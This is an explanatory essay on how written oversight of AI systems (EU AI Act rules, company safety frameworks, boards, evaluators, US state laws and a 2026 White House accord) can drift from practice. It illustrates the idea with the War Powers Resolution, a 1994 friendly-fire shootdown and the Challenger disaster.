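# How written oversight of AI systems drifts in practice

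## What oversight of AI systems requires on paper

Oversight of AI systems means that people check what an AI system, or the organisation behind it, is doing, and correct or stop it where necessary. For example, a caseworker reads a file before acting on a computer's recommendation. A company tests a new model for dangerous abilities before selling it, its board can dismiss the executives, and a regulator can fine the firm. Laws, company policies, contracts and corporate charters set out these arrangements, and people follow these texts closely, loosely or not at all. To judge which, we need to know what each text requires, who may change it, who can see whether anyone follows it, and what happens if nobody does.

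A city's benefits office, for example, might use software that flags some claims as possible fraud, and its rules might require a clerk to check every flag before anyone stops a payment. The clerk is the *overseer*, the person or body that a text makes responsible for checking, approving or stopping something. The *operator* is the person or organisation whose work the overseer checks. Here it is the office, as the user of the software, but elsewhere it may be an AI company or a government agency. The *written form* is what the text of the rule requires, which here is that a person check each flag once before the payment stops.

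Even this rule leaves much open, including how long a check should take and what the clerk has to look at. The director who issued it could rewrite it in an afternoon, whereas changing a statute would need a vote of the legislature. The clerk works for the operator. If she signs flags without reading them, a supervisor might notice from a sample of files, or a claimant might find out on appeal, but quite possibly nobody would. The arrangements below involve larger operators but raise similar questions about what the rule leaves open, who can change it, whom the overseer works for, and who would notice if the checks weren't done.

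### Human review of single decisions

The clerk's task is an instance of *human review*, a requirement that a person check an AI system's output or action before or after it takes effect. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains a general version of this requirement. It covers "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes software public authorities use to grant or withdraw benefits, so the clerk's system would probably fall under it if her office were in Europe. Providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use, and the oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). The person overseeing the system must be able to override or stop it, and to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output. *EU AI Act human oversight*, a commentary,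 describes the clause on over-reliance as unusual drafting for a regulation. Under Article 26, the deployer, which is the organisation that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The fifth paragraph of *Article 14* sets a stricter rule for certain biometric systems, such as remote face recognition. Nobody may act on an identification from these systems until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Law enforcement, migration, border and asylum authorities are exempt where EU or national law considers this requirement disproportionate. The exception is wide because these authorities are among the most likely users.

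None of this binds anyone yet. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but in July the European Parliament and the Council postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Commission's *Article 14* page shows the amended text as of 27 July. The duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include benefits decisions, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. From those dates, national market surveillance authorities will check compliance, and a company that violates the article could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether and how much to fine its own public bodies, so the benefits office might face no fine.

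### Company safety frameworks

Article 14 concerns systems in use. Companies have mostly set their own rules on whether to train or release a very capable model. A *safety framework* is an AI company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve companies had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, for instance at helping a novice make a biological weapon, at which the company commits to stronger safeguards.

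Most also contained some form of *pause pledge*, a commitment to stop training or release if safeguards are inadequate. By METR's count, nine companies set conditions for halting release and eight set conditions for halting development. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft did both. Naver, Amazon and xAI set conditions only for release, Magic and Nvidia only for development, and Cohere for neither. A pledge that covers only public release leaves out *internal deployment*, a company's use of a model in its own work before or without releasing it. OpenAI's framework sets separate requirements for release and development. A model at its "High" threshold needs safeguards against misuse before release and security controls during development, while a model at the "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

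Safety frameworks also differ in how firmly they commit companies to act. Meta wrote that "we will stop development" if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk. xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". Only Meta's statement includes a definite action that outsiders can look for.

A company can rewrite its own framework. All twelve frameworks provided for updates, and Anthropic has since replaced the version that METR compared. Company staff are usually the ones who know whether the company is following its policy. At OpenAI, for example, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the accounts of how each danger could arise. A violation on its own used to bring little beyond embarrassment, but the state laws described below have begun to change that.

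### Boards and trusts above management

In most companies, the managers bound by a safety framework also decide what it means. Corporate charters place a board above them that can demand information and replace the chief executive. Some AI companies have added another body whose members are supposed to weigh the public interest against profit. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares in the company, can elect a majority of its directors. At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation appoints the directors of the commercial company.

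Anthropic said in 2023 that a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders can change the powers of its Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent. A board can usually change the remit of its own committees. Directors get their information largely from management, and outsiders learn even less. If a board neglects its duty, the remedies are a shareholder lawsuit, a vote to replace directors or, where a charity holds control, action by a state attorney general.

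### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators are independent organisations that test a company's models or examine its safety procedures. They generally work under a contract with the company, which either side can decline to sign and both can agree to amend. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, published in the days after the White House accord, found no uniform rules on how evaluators work with companies or what their reports must contain. Several evaluation organisations have voluntarily adopted a set of minimum operating conditions called AEF-1, which includes questions about conflicts of interest and a note that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Companies are not bound by the standard, and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days for OpenAI's model Astra.

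Some evaluators publish their full reports, so readers can see the terms. Otherwise the public depends on the "system card", the report a company issues with a new model, which may give few details of the testing. An evaluator who finds the terms inadequate can refuse the work or complain publicly. Anthropic went beyond short contracts in September 2026, when it announced that staff of the consulting firm Accenture would serve as *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access to its internal systems, records or staff.

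NPR reported that no law mandates third-party evaluation and that the EU's AI Act recommends it without requiring it. Illinois comes closest to an exception, since *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists safety audits among the requirements of Illinois law. The two accounts are compatible if the audits cover a company's procedures, because an auditor can confirm that a company followed its own policy without testing the model.

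### Public regulators

An operator cannot simply decline to deal with a regulator, as it can with the other overseers. The European Commission is the regulator for general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots and coding agents. Providers of these models have had legal duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Under the AI Act, it may demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". They can demonstrate compliance through a voluntary code of practice, whose signatories undertake to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached.

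In the United States, the binding texts are state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a "large frontier developer" to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, as METR quotes the statute. The developer writes its own framework and can change it, but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and only the attorney general can bring a case. The strength of that case depends partly on how firmly the company worded its framework, because a statement of what the company "may" do is hard to violate. Crowell & Moring report that in October 2026 California added laws that create a process for validating AI auditors.

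New York has enacted the RAISE Act, but most of it is not yet in effect. It will require large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents from 1 January 2027, the date given in Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will have to register from November 2026. Illinois has passed a law providing for safety audits.

State legislatures can amend these laws. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a less strict version built around notices to the public, before any court had ruled on suits by xAI and the federal Justice Department against the original. The privacy group EPIC objected that the replacement removed important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The same article describes the past year's federal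 attempts to override state AI laws: a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to sue states, a White House framework, and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission. None of these is a statute, and the state laws stand unless a court or Congress overrides them.

As of 2 December, Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, according to Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The leading House bill is the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The version introduced in July would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. On 19 November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, released an outline that would let more protective state laws stand. Broadband Breakfast's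 *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes this change as a federal floor. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan may advance the new version without her Republican co-author. Democrats will control both chambers from January.

The federal executive has a procedure for examining frontier models before release, which President Trump ordered in June 2026 and which is voluntary for companies. The administration did not publish the rulebook, as Nolan (2026) reported in August in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was still asking for it, arguing that Congress needs the text to legislate and that the public must be able to oversee the government's reviews. Without the text, outsiders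 cannot compare the procedure in practice with its written rules.

### The White House accord of September 2026

The most recent federal instrument is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a public one-page document that Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" became the administration's official term for AI that day. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives the accord's subtitle as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company undertakes to monitor its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that they do not break into technical systems. An internal team is to verify that this monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator is to assess the same thing. An independent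 committee of the board is to receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes the problems they identify.

The one-page accord combines several of the arrangements described above and leaves most of the details to the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no government-appointed auditor and no prescribed testing method. The signatories are to meet regularly to set standards among themselves, which Crowell & Moring think may raise antitrust concerns. The accord's only mention of legislation is that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

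A company breaks no law by ignoring the accord, but the accord could still acquire some legal weight indirectly. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name* (2026), another law firm's briefing, observes that voluntary commitments can over time shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. That could matter in a negligence suit, where a court asks what a reasonable company would have done.

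On 4 October Trump then announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, including the Director of National Intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due around the beginning of February 2027. On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories, with SpaceX in xAI's place, and the White House announced dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists. By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The wording on boards is softer, saying that the companies "will aim to have" an independent board committee meet by the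 same January date to review compliance. The accord sets no legal penalty for missing a date.

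## What counts as drift and what does not

Suppose the clerks in the benefits office read each flagged file carefully in the first year, skim most in the second, and sign them in batches by the third, while the director's rule that they check every flag stays the same. This is *drift*, a gap between the written rule and practice that grows over time without a decision by anyone entitled to change the rule.

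The three tests for drift are whether the text stayed the same, whether practice changed, and who decided on any change. The table applies them to four things that might happen in the office.

| What happens | Did the text stay the same? | Did practice move? | Who decided? | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The director amends the rule so that clerks check one flag in ten | No | Yes | The director, who may change the rule | Open revision |
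| A clerk signs one file unread on a busy Friday | Yes | No, this is a single act | The clerk | Breach |
| The clerks have never opened the files | Yes | No, it fell short from the first day | The clerks, or nobody | Under-implementation |
| The clerks read the files at first and later stop | Yes | Yes | The clerks and their supervisor, who may not change the rule | Drift |

A breach can become drift if leaving the file unread becomes a habit every Friday and nobody objects. Under-implementation and drift can look identical to an inspector who visits once, in the third year, and finds a stack of unread files. She needs evidence from an earlier date to tell them apart.

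Drift doesn't have to be an accident. If a supervisor orders the clerks to hurry, knowing what will happen, the result is still drift because the supervisor has no power to change the rule. The case is less clear when the director tells the clerks at a meeting to skim but leaves the written rule as it was. If the office's rules change only on publication, her instruction doesn't change the rule, so the gap counts as drift. If she can change rules by word of mouth, she has revised this one, and the remaining problem is that claimants are reading an outdated copy.

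### Capture, decoupling, function creep and policy drift

*Capture* means the overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. It can occur without drift. A regulator who hopes for a job in the industry might openly weaken a rule through the proper procedure, then enforce the weaker rule faithfully. Drift can also occur without capture, as when overworked clerks stop reading files although they have no particular sympathy for the office's management.

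In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described *decoupling*, in which an organisation under outside pressure sets up formal structures that make it look legitimate but runs its real work separately from them. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (Frimpong, 2026) applies the idea to AI, with examples such as advisory committees that have no veto and ethical principles that nobody enforces. It also proposes that more regulation may leave an organisation with less control over its AI systems, because the regulation divides responsibility among so many departments that none can step in. The paper is conceptual and does not test this claim.

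Drift requires a change over time, whereas decoupling can exist by design from the first day. If a committee's charter only ever gave it the right to advise, its lack of a veto is not drift, however little the committee matters, because practice matches the text. If the charter gives it a veto and managers gradually stop bringing decisions to it, that is drift, and the committee may end up decoupled as a result.

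*Function creep* concerns what people use a system for. *The Concept of Function Creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". If the benefits office started using its fraud scores to decide which claimants to report to the immigration authorities, that would be function creep, even if a clerk still checked every flag. It would also be drift if a rule limited the scores to fraud and nobody with the authority to change that rule had done so.

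Koops thinks the word "creep" is useful in debate because it draws attention to a change of kind that looks like a change of degree. An essay published by the AI Now Institute objects that definitions such as his treat function creep as an exception, when the possibility of adding new functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems and people should expect it. A similar objection might apply to drift, which may be what ordinarily happens to rules. The tests above don't assume that drift is rare, because a definition can't settle how common something is.

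The political scientist Jacob Hacker uses "drift" in a different sense, which is now common in his field. In *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004), Hacker examined American social programmes whose rules had hardly changed since the 1970s but which protected people less and less. Such *policy drift* happens mainly because the world around a policy changes. In his simplest cases, a rule's effect changes even though officials still apply the same rule in the same way.

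One of Hacker's examples is ERISA, a 1974 law on employee benefits. A little-noticed clause exempted health plans from state regulation if employers financed them directly. At the time, independent insurers ran most plans and pooled risks across many firms. Companies then rushed to set up exempt plans, and state efforts to extend health coverage reached fewer workers. Employers who liked this outcome could preserve it without a new law by blocking any amendment to the clause, which they did fairly easily. Hacker argues more broadly that policy drift often looks like a natural process when organised groups are in fact preventing an update.

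Something similar could happen to AI laws. Suppose Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, which covers models above a threshold of computing operations, and developers later learned to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computation. Regulators could apply the law exactly as written while it covered fewer and fewer of the models its drafters worried about. By the tests above this is not drift, because practice never departs from the text. Policy drift like this calls for a new text, while the benefits office could solve its problem by having the clerks read the files again.

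Drift in the strict sense is closer to what Hacker, following Kathleen Thelen, calls *conversion*, in which the people working within a policy use it for other purposes without formally changing it. He expects conversion where a text is hard to amend and the people who apply it have wide discretion. The American law on war powers meets both conditions.

### The War Powers Resolution of 1973

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over President Nixon's veto, in the last years of the Vietnam War. The resolution requires a president who sends forces into hostilities to report to Congress within 48 hours. He must then end the operation within 60 days unless Congress has declared war, authorised the operation or extended the deadline, or cannot meet because of an armed attack on the country. He can take up to 30 more days if he certifies that he needs them to withdraw the troops safely. Congress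 is the overseer here and the president is the operator. NDTV's *Why 60-day War Powers Resolution Deadline Doesn't Constrain Presidents* (2026) explains that, under the original design, the operation had to stop automatically if Congress did nothing.

Part of this design changed openly. The 1973 text also let the two chambers order a withdrawal by concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president for signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court declared various kinds of legislative veto unconstitutional. Congress then created a fast procedure for ordering a withdrawal by ordinary legislation, which a president can veto. The Court and Congress each had the authority to make these decisions, so the changes were not drift.

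The War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit has not changed since 1973, but presidents have found more and more ways to continue military operations past it. Bill Clinton's administration relied on existing funding, although the resolution rules out treating appropriations as authorisation. Barack Obama's administration relied on the word "hostilities", which the resolution does not define. In 2011, when American forces were still taking part in NATO's air campaign in Libya after 60 days, the State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh, told the Senate that the operation fell short of hostilities because the mission, the danger to American forces, the risk of escalation and the military means were all limited. In 2025 the Trump administration reasoned similarly about its strikes on boats it said were carrying drugs, whose crews could hardly endanger American personnel.

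The administration needed a different argument for the 2026 war with Iran, because the first weeks of that war were plainly hostilities. American and Israeli forces attacked on 28 February and President Trump notified Congress on 2 March, which put the 60-day deadline at 1 May. A ceasefire began on 8 April. On 30 April Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that the 60-day clock "pauses or stops in a ceasefire". According to Newsmax's *Hegseth* (2026), this appeared to be the first time the administration had made the argument. The next day Trump wrote to Congress that hostilities had "terminated", but he also made clear that the war might be far from over, as PBS News' *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply* (2026) reported.

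Trump sent Congress a notice that hostilities with Iran had resumed on 7 July, which by his account opened a new 60-day window, according to The Straits Times' *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed* (2026). Counted from that date, the window closed in early September. Later that month NIAC Action, an Iranian-American advocacy group, asked a federal court to declare the continuing operations, including a naval blockade, unconstitutional. By then senior officials were also arguing that the conflict no longer counted as a war because the strikes had become less intense, according to the L.A. Times' *Trump calls it a war, then a 'military conflict.'* (2026). Vice President JD Vance said, "I wouldn't call it a war right now."

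The executive has an arguable legal case. Congress left "hostilities" undefined, so the president must decide whether a quiet ceasefire qualifies in order to apply the law. A senior official argued in April that American and Iranian forces had not exchanged fire for more than three weeks. If hostilities had ended, the president had already done what the deadline requires. Iran later attacked commercial ships, which Trump considered a violation of a memorandum of 17 June, and the renewed fighting could reasonably count as a new episode with its own report and 60-day deadline. Trump also maintains that the operations fall within his constitutional authority as commander in chief, which a statute could not take away. The administration did not hide any of this reasoning from Congress, and by its own count it had given members more than 30 briefings by the end of April.

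Critics answer that the statute's listed exceptions do not include a ceasefire. The L.A. Times opinion article *Trump is waging an illegal, costly war in Iran* (2026) argues on this basis that the war became unlawful on 1 May. Katherine Yon Ebright of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, makes a similar point in Attack of the Fanboy's *Trump's administration declared the Iran war "terminated" to dodge a legal bullet*, and adds that executive branch lawyers have a long history of finding ways past the deadline.

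Critics also dispute that hostilities had really stopped, because American forces were still blockading Iran and boarding ships during the ceasefire. The law professor David Super told Talking Points Memo, for *Trump Admin, GOP Leadership Scramble To Explain*, that the 30-day extension did not help the president either, because it exists for withdrawing troops and Trump had shown no interest in withdrawing any. Conservatives as well as the left objected to restarting the clock. *'Not How It Works'* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes one conservative who denied that the resolution gives a president "a 'free' 60 days". If it did, a president could fight for 59 days, pause, and begin again as often as he liked.

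### Whether open reinterpretation is drift

The text of the 60-day limit stayed the same while practice changed, so whether this counts as drift depends on who decided on the change. One could argue that the president and Congress settled it together. The president stated his reading publicly, and Congress could have responded by cutting off money or passing a clearer law. It did neither, which might look like consent.

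The votes of 2026 make this hard to believe. On 23 June the Senate joined the House in directing the president to withdraw from hostilities with Iran. *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (Zengerle, 2026) reports that the two chambers had never both done this before under the 1973 law. Trump ignored the vote. It was a concurrent resolution, a procedure that administrations of both parties have argued is unconstitutional, according to CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*. To bind him beyond dispute, Congress would have to pass a law and then override his veto with two-thirds of each chamber. Under the 1973 design, a president needed a majority in Congress to continue past 60 days, but now his opponents need that two-thirds to stop him. Congress's failure to reach it is therefore little evidence of consent.

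The courts have not settled what the law means either. Judges have often dismissed war powers suits, including those over Kosovo and Libya, because the plaintiffs could not show a concrete injury of their own or because the judges considered the dispute political, as Scripps News' *Iranian-American group sues Trump, claiming Iran war is unconstitutional without Congressional approval* explains. The interpretation of the president's own lawyers therefore stands by default. They may interpret the statute to advise him, but neither they nor the president alone may amend it.

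A defender of the president would reply that there is no gap, because he followed the statute as properly understood. We can test this reply without settling every legal point by asking what the limit would still forbid. If limited operations are not hostilities, a ceasefire stops the clock, renewed fighting restarts it and reduced intensity ends the war, then the deadline seems to apply to little except heavy combat that continues for two months without a break. Congress is unlikely to have overridden a veto to impose such a narrow limit. The narrowing of "hostilities" therefore looks like drift, although the case is stronger for the 2026 arguments taken together than for Libya alone.

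This case counts as drift, even if the law never worked well, because the arguments for excusing military action from it have expanded over time. In 2011 the administration excused a limited air campaign in support of allies. In 2026 the arguments covered a war whose major combat operations lasted about six weeks, by Vance's own account, and which then resumed. David Janovsky of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has called the law fairly ineffective over its whole 50-year history. If that were the full story, the case would be under-implementation instead.

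Trump's refusal to obey the June resolution belongs in a different category from the 60-day argument, because it was a breach only if the clause on concurrent resolutions is valid. Uncertainty about the clause has also affected how senators vote. Another concurrent resolution failed by 48 to 51 after the midterm elections. Thom Tillis, a Republican who had backed an earlier one, voted no and told CBS News that it was "just a statement from Congress". Murray reports in *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump's war in Iran* that Senator Tim Kaine, who has led the Democrats' efforts, is now looking at the funding bills instead.

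Openness did make a practical difference, because Kaine could dispute Hegseth's reading at the same hearing and senators of both parties could question the restarted clock in July. Their objections didn't stop the operation, but each step has a date and a stated reason. If the lawyers had kept their reading secret, Congress might not have known there was anything to dispute.

### Two thought experiments

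If the benefits software produces 100 flags in the first year and 40 are wrong, a careful clerk approves 60. If the software improves so that only five flags in 100 are wrong by the third year, the same clerk, working just as carefully, approves 95. Her approval rate has risen by more than half, but this is not drift, because the rule requires her to check each flag and she still does. A clerk who signs everything unread would approve all 100 in both years, which is 40 more than she approves in the first year but only five more in the third. As a system improves, the approval rate becomes a poorer guide to whether anyone is checking. A supervisor would learn more by planting some false flags and counting how many each clerk catches.

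Now suppose the careful clerk starts to skim because the software has become so good. Her judgement may be sound, and the time she saves might do more good elsewhere. This is still drift, because the rule requires a check of every flag and she can't change it. Drift is not necessarily harmful. Here, the director might sensibly measure the error rate and then amend the rule, keeping some full checks in case the software gets worse again.

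In the other thought experiment, the operator can edit its own rules. An AI company's safety framework promises tests before every internal deployment. In January staff skip the tests for small updates, and at the end of the month the company edits the framework to exempt small updates. In February they skip the tests for models that only engineers use, and the company edits the framework again to exempt those models. By December the framework requires tests only before public release, and the company complies with it fully.

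Each month, practice drifted slightly from the text, and the company then openly revised the text to match. An outsider who compares December's practice with December's text finds no gap, although most of the tests have gone. The framework no longer constrains the company and only describes what it does. The absence of drift is therefore weak evidence of good oversight when a company can change the text. California's SB 53 would make the sequence easier to see, because the company would have to publish and justify its edits, but the law would still permit every step. Companies do rewrite their frameworks, as Anthropic did in 2026, and a rewrite should be judged on its content as well as on whether the company had the right to make it.

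### Whether a text has a meaning to drift from

All of this assumes that a text has a definite meaning, which legal theorists have reason to question. Legal concepts have "open texture", which means their words leave some cases undecided. A chapter published by COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, treats this as valuable because the ambiguity of ordinary language lets people contest interpretations that affect them. On this view, "hostilities" never had a settled meaning for presidents to depart from, and calling the latest reading drift means siding with an earlier one.

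The objection holds in some cases. Reasonable people can disagree about whether a two-minute look at a file is a "check", and an outsider who says that practice has drifted may only be stating a preference. But not every rule is open-textured. Sixty days is a specific number, and one person cannot satisfy a rule that requires two people to verify an identification. The same COHUBICOL chapter treats both predictability and contestability as central to the rule of law, since people can't plan their conduct around words that might mean anything.

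The definition also doesn't require a text to have a single true meaning. A critic only has to show how the people who wrote or first applied the text understood it, and that practice has since moved away from that understanding without a decision by anyone entitled to change the text. The clerks' practice in their first year is the baseline for the word "check". The baseline for "hostilities" is less certain, and a critic who alleges drift should say which earlier reading she is using and who held it.

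## Why drift is expected, premise by premise

Scholars of bureaucracy and of accidents have long argued that practice tends to move away from written rules, even if nobody sets out to evade them. Their reasons come from different fields but fit together into one argument with four premises:

1. No text covers every case, so the people who apply it have to fill gaps.
2. The operator bears the cost of complying, while the harm that compliance prevents stays unseen.
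3. When a departure from the text causes no visible harm, people come to treat it as normal.
4. Correcting a departure is slow, or needs several parties to agree.

Gaps allow practice to change, and burdens push the change in a particular direction. Habit then keeps practice from changing back, and if correction is difficult, nobody else reverses the change either. Where one of these premises fails, drift should be less likely or stop sooner. For instance, the director of the benefits office can correct her clerks in an afternoon, so drift there should last only as long as she doesn't notice it or doesn't mind.

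### Texts leave gaps

In *The Political Economy of Law*, a survey of research on how officials shape the law, McNollgast (the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Barry Weingast and the economist Roger Noll) write that carrying out a law inevitably involves some power to make it. For example, clerks following the director's rule to "check" each flag have to decide what a check involves.

One objection is that legislators often leave gaps on purpose. Congress may leave details to the executive because it can't predict how a policy will turn out and an agency can adapt more easily to new information. Congress may also want the president to take the blame for a controversial decision. An official who fills such a gap is doing what Congress wanted, so filling it isn't drift.

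The objection is right about gaps themselves, but a habit that people form in a gap can spread to cases the text does cover. Newcomers who learn the job from colleagues may never find out which parts are written down. Something like this happened before one of the worst friendly fire accidents in American military aviation.

After the Gulf War of 1991, a multinational coalition patrolled a no-fly zone over northern Iraq to protect Kurdish refugees. On 14 April 1994, in clear weather, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters there and killed all 26 people on board. The same AWACS, an aircraft that carries radar and a team of controllers, was controlling both flights. Leveson, Allen and Storey reconstruct what the pilots, controllers and commanders knew in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*.

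One AWACS controller handled aircraft on their way to the zone and had to hand them over to a second controller when they entered it. Crews didn't hand over helicopters, which usually stayed just inside the border for a short time. Leveson and colleagues think this practice probably evolved because two handovers per trip seemed inefficient. It appeared safe until 14 April, when the Black Hawks flew on towards Irbil, deep in the zone. The second controller didn't know they were there, and the first thought they were still near the border.

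The helicopters were also still using the radio frequency and identification code for flights outside the zone. The lead F-15 pilot checked their identity electronically, got no clear friendly answer, flew past to look at them and mistook them for Iraqi helicopters of a Russian type. He then fired without waiting for the approval that the rules of engagement required from the commander aboard the AWACS.

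In his book *Friendly Fire*, Snook, an Army lieutenant colonel with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, attributed the accident to *practical drift*, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". On his account, the accident didn't require anyone to behave strangely.

Only some of what went wrong that day was drift in the strict sense. The helicopters entered the zone before fighters had swept it for hostile aircraft, but they had an official exemption from the rule on sweeps. That was an open revision, although nobody told the fighter pilots about it. The lead pilot's failure to wait for approval was a breach. The missing handover is closer to drift, but nobody had ever written a handover procedure for helicopters, so the crews were partly filling a gap. The clearest case of drift may be the rules of engagement. Briefings had simplified them, and some pilots no longer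 knew that they had to consider whether an unidentified aircraft was in distress or carrying a defector.

Snook attributes the missed handover to a broken computer terminal that interfered with communication between the two controllers. Leveson's team reply that crews normally didn't hand helicopters over even when the two controllers sat side by side. If they are right, the practice was established before that day, which supports drift over bad luck as the explanation. Still, investigators examined this flight so closely because people died, and a single accident can't show how common such drift is.

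### Compliance costs the operator, who rarely sees the harm it prevents

Each skipped handover saved the controllers effort, and they weren't the ones flying in the helicopters. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. One person, the principal, wants another, the agent, to do something that benefits the principal but burdens the agent, and can't enforce the agent's promise perfectly or without using resources. In *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989), McCubbins, Noll and Weingast applied this idea to the legislators who pass a law and the agency that carries it out.

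In 1997 the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described how such pressures act on a whole organisation. He pictured the possible ways of doing a job as an area with three edges. The organisation goes broke beyond the first edge, the staff have more work than they can bear beyond the second, and an accident happens beyond the third. Managers push work away from the first edge by cutting costs, and staff push it away from the second by finding easier ways to do things. Both tend to move the work towards an accident.

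People feel a budget cut or a long shift immediately, but they usually can't see the limit of safe operation until they have crossed it. In a system with several layers of protection, someone who skips one layer will probably notice no effect because the others still work. The people responsible for the other layers may be skipping steps too.

Leveson and colleagues describe the AWACS crews in similar terms, as a case of "migration toward the boundaries of safe behavior". Defence budgets were shrinking while the military took on more operations, and the crews were working faster than ever before. The crew on duty on 14 April had done one simulator session together instead of the required two. Experienced staff were on board to show them how things worked in the zone, but one was taking a break in the galley and another had gone to read and nap.

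Rasmussen's picture gives no way to measure how close work is to an edge, so after any accident an investigator can say that the work had crossed one. The picture is mainly useful for deciding where to look before an accident. If he is right, people are likely to first drop the checks that are most burdensome and whose benefits are hardest to see.

Operators may often suffer from the harm too, which gives them their own reasons to test carefully. An AI company whose model helped someone attack a hospital, for example, might lose customers and face lawsuits. This incentive is strongest when the harm comes quickly and people can trace it to the company. Even then, an engineer who skips a test to meet a deadline benefits right away, while her employer bears most of any later damage.

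McCubbins and colleagues describe another way to keep agents honest, called a "fire alarm". Legislators don't have to inspect everything themselves if the people a law is meant to help can detect violations and complain. The benefits office has a fire alarm, because a claimant whose payment stops will notice. But if an AI company skips a test before using a model internally, outsiders may not notice, at least until something goes wrong.

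Someone also has to respond to the alarm. According to testimony that Leveson and colleagues cite, helicopter pilots complained in October 1993, six months before the shootdown, that fighters were locking their radar onto them too often. The pilots said they urgently needed a way to talk to the fighters by radio. The Army installed new radios in the Black Hawks only after the accident.

### Departures without visible harm become normal

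The best-known study of how people get used to a danger concerns the space shuttle Challenger. The joints of the shuttle's booster rockets had rubber seals, called O-rings, to keep hot gas from escaping. Engineers found problems with the seals after earlier flights and used heat-resistant putty as extra sealant. The shuttle kept returning safely, so NASA came to view the problem as an acceptable risk, as Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts.

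On the evening of 27 January 1986, 34 people in three locations prepared for a telephone conference about the next day's launch of the space shuttle Challenger, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. The overnight forecast was 22°F (−5.5°C). Engineers warned about the cold but didn't have enough data to persuade NASA's managers that flying was unsafe. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after take-off, killing all seven people on board.

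The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), concluded that the launch was a disastrous mistake, not misconduct. She called the underlying process the *normalisation of deviance*, in which people gradually accept departures from a safety norm until these seem routine. Once managers have accepted a fault, they may ask an objector to prove that it is dangerous, when originally they might have asked for proof that it was safe.

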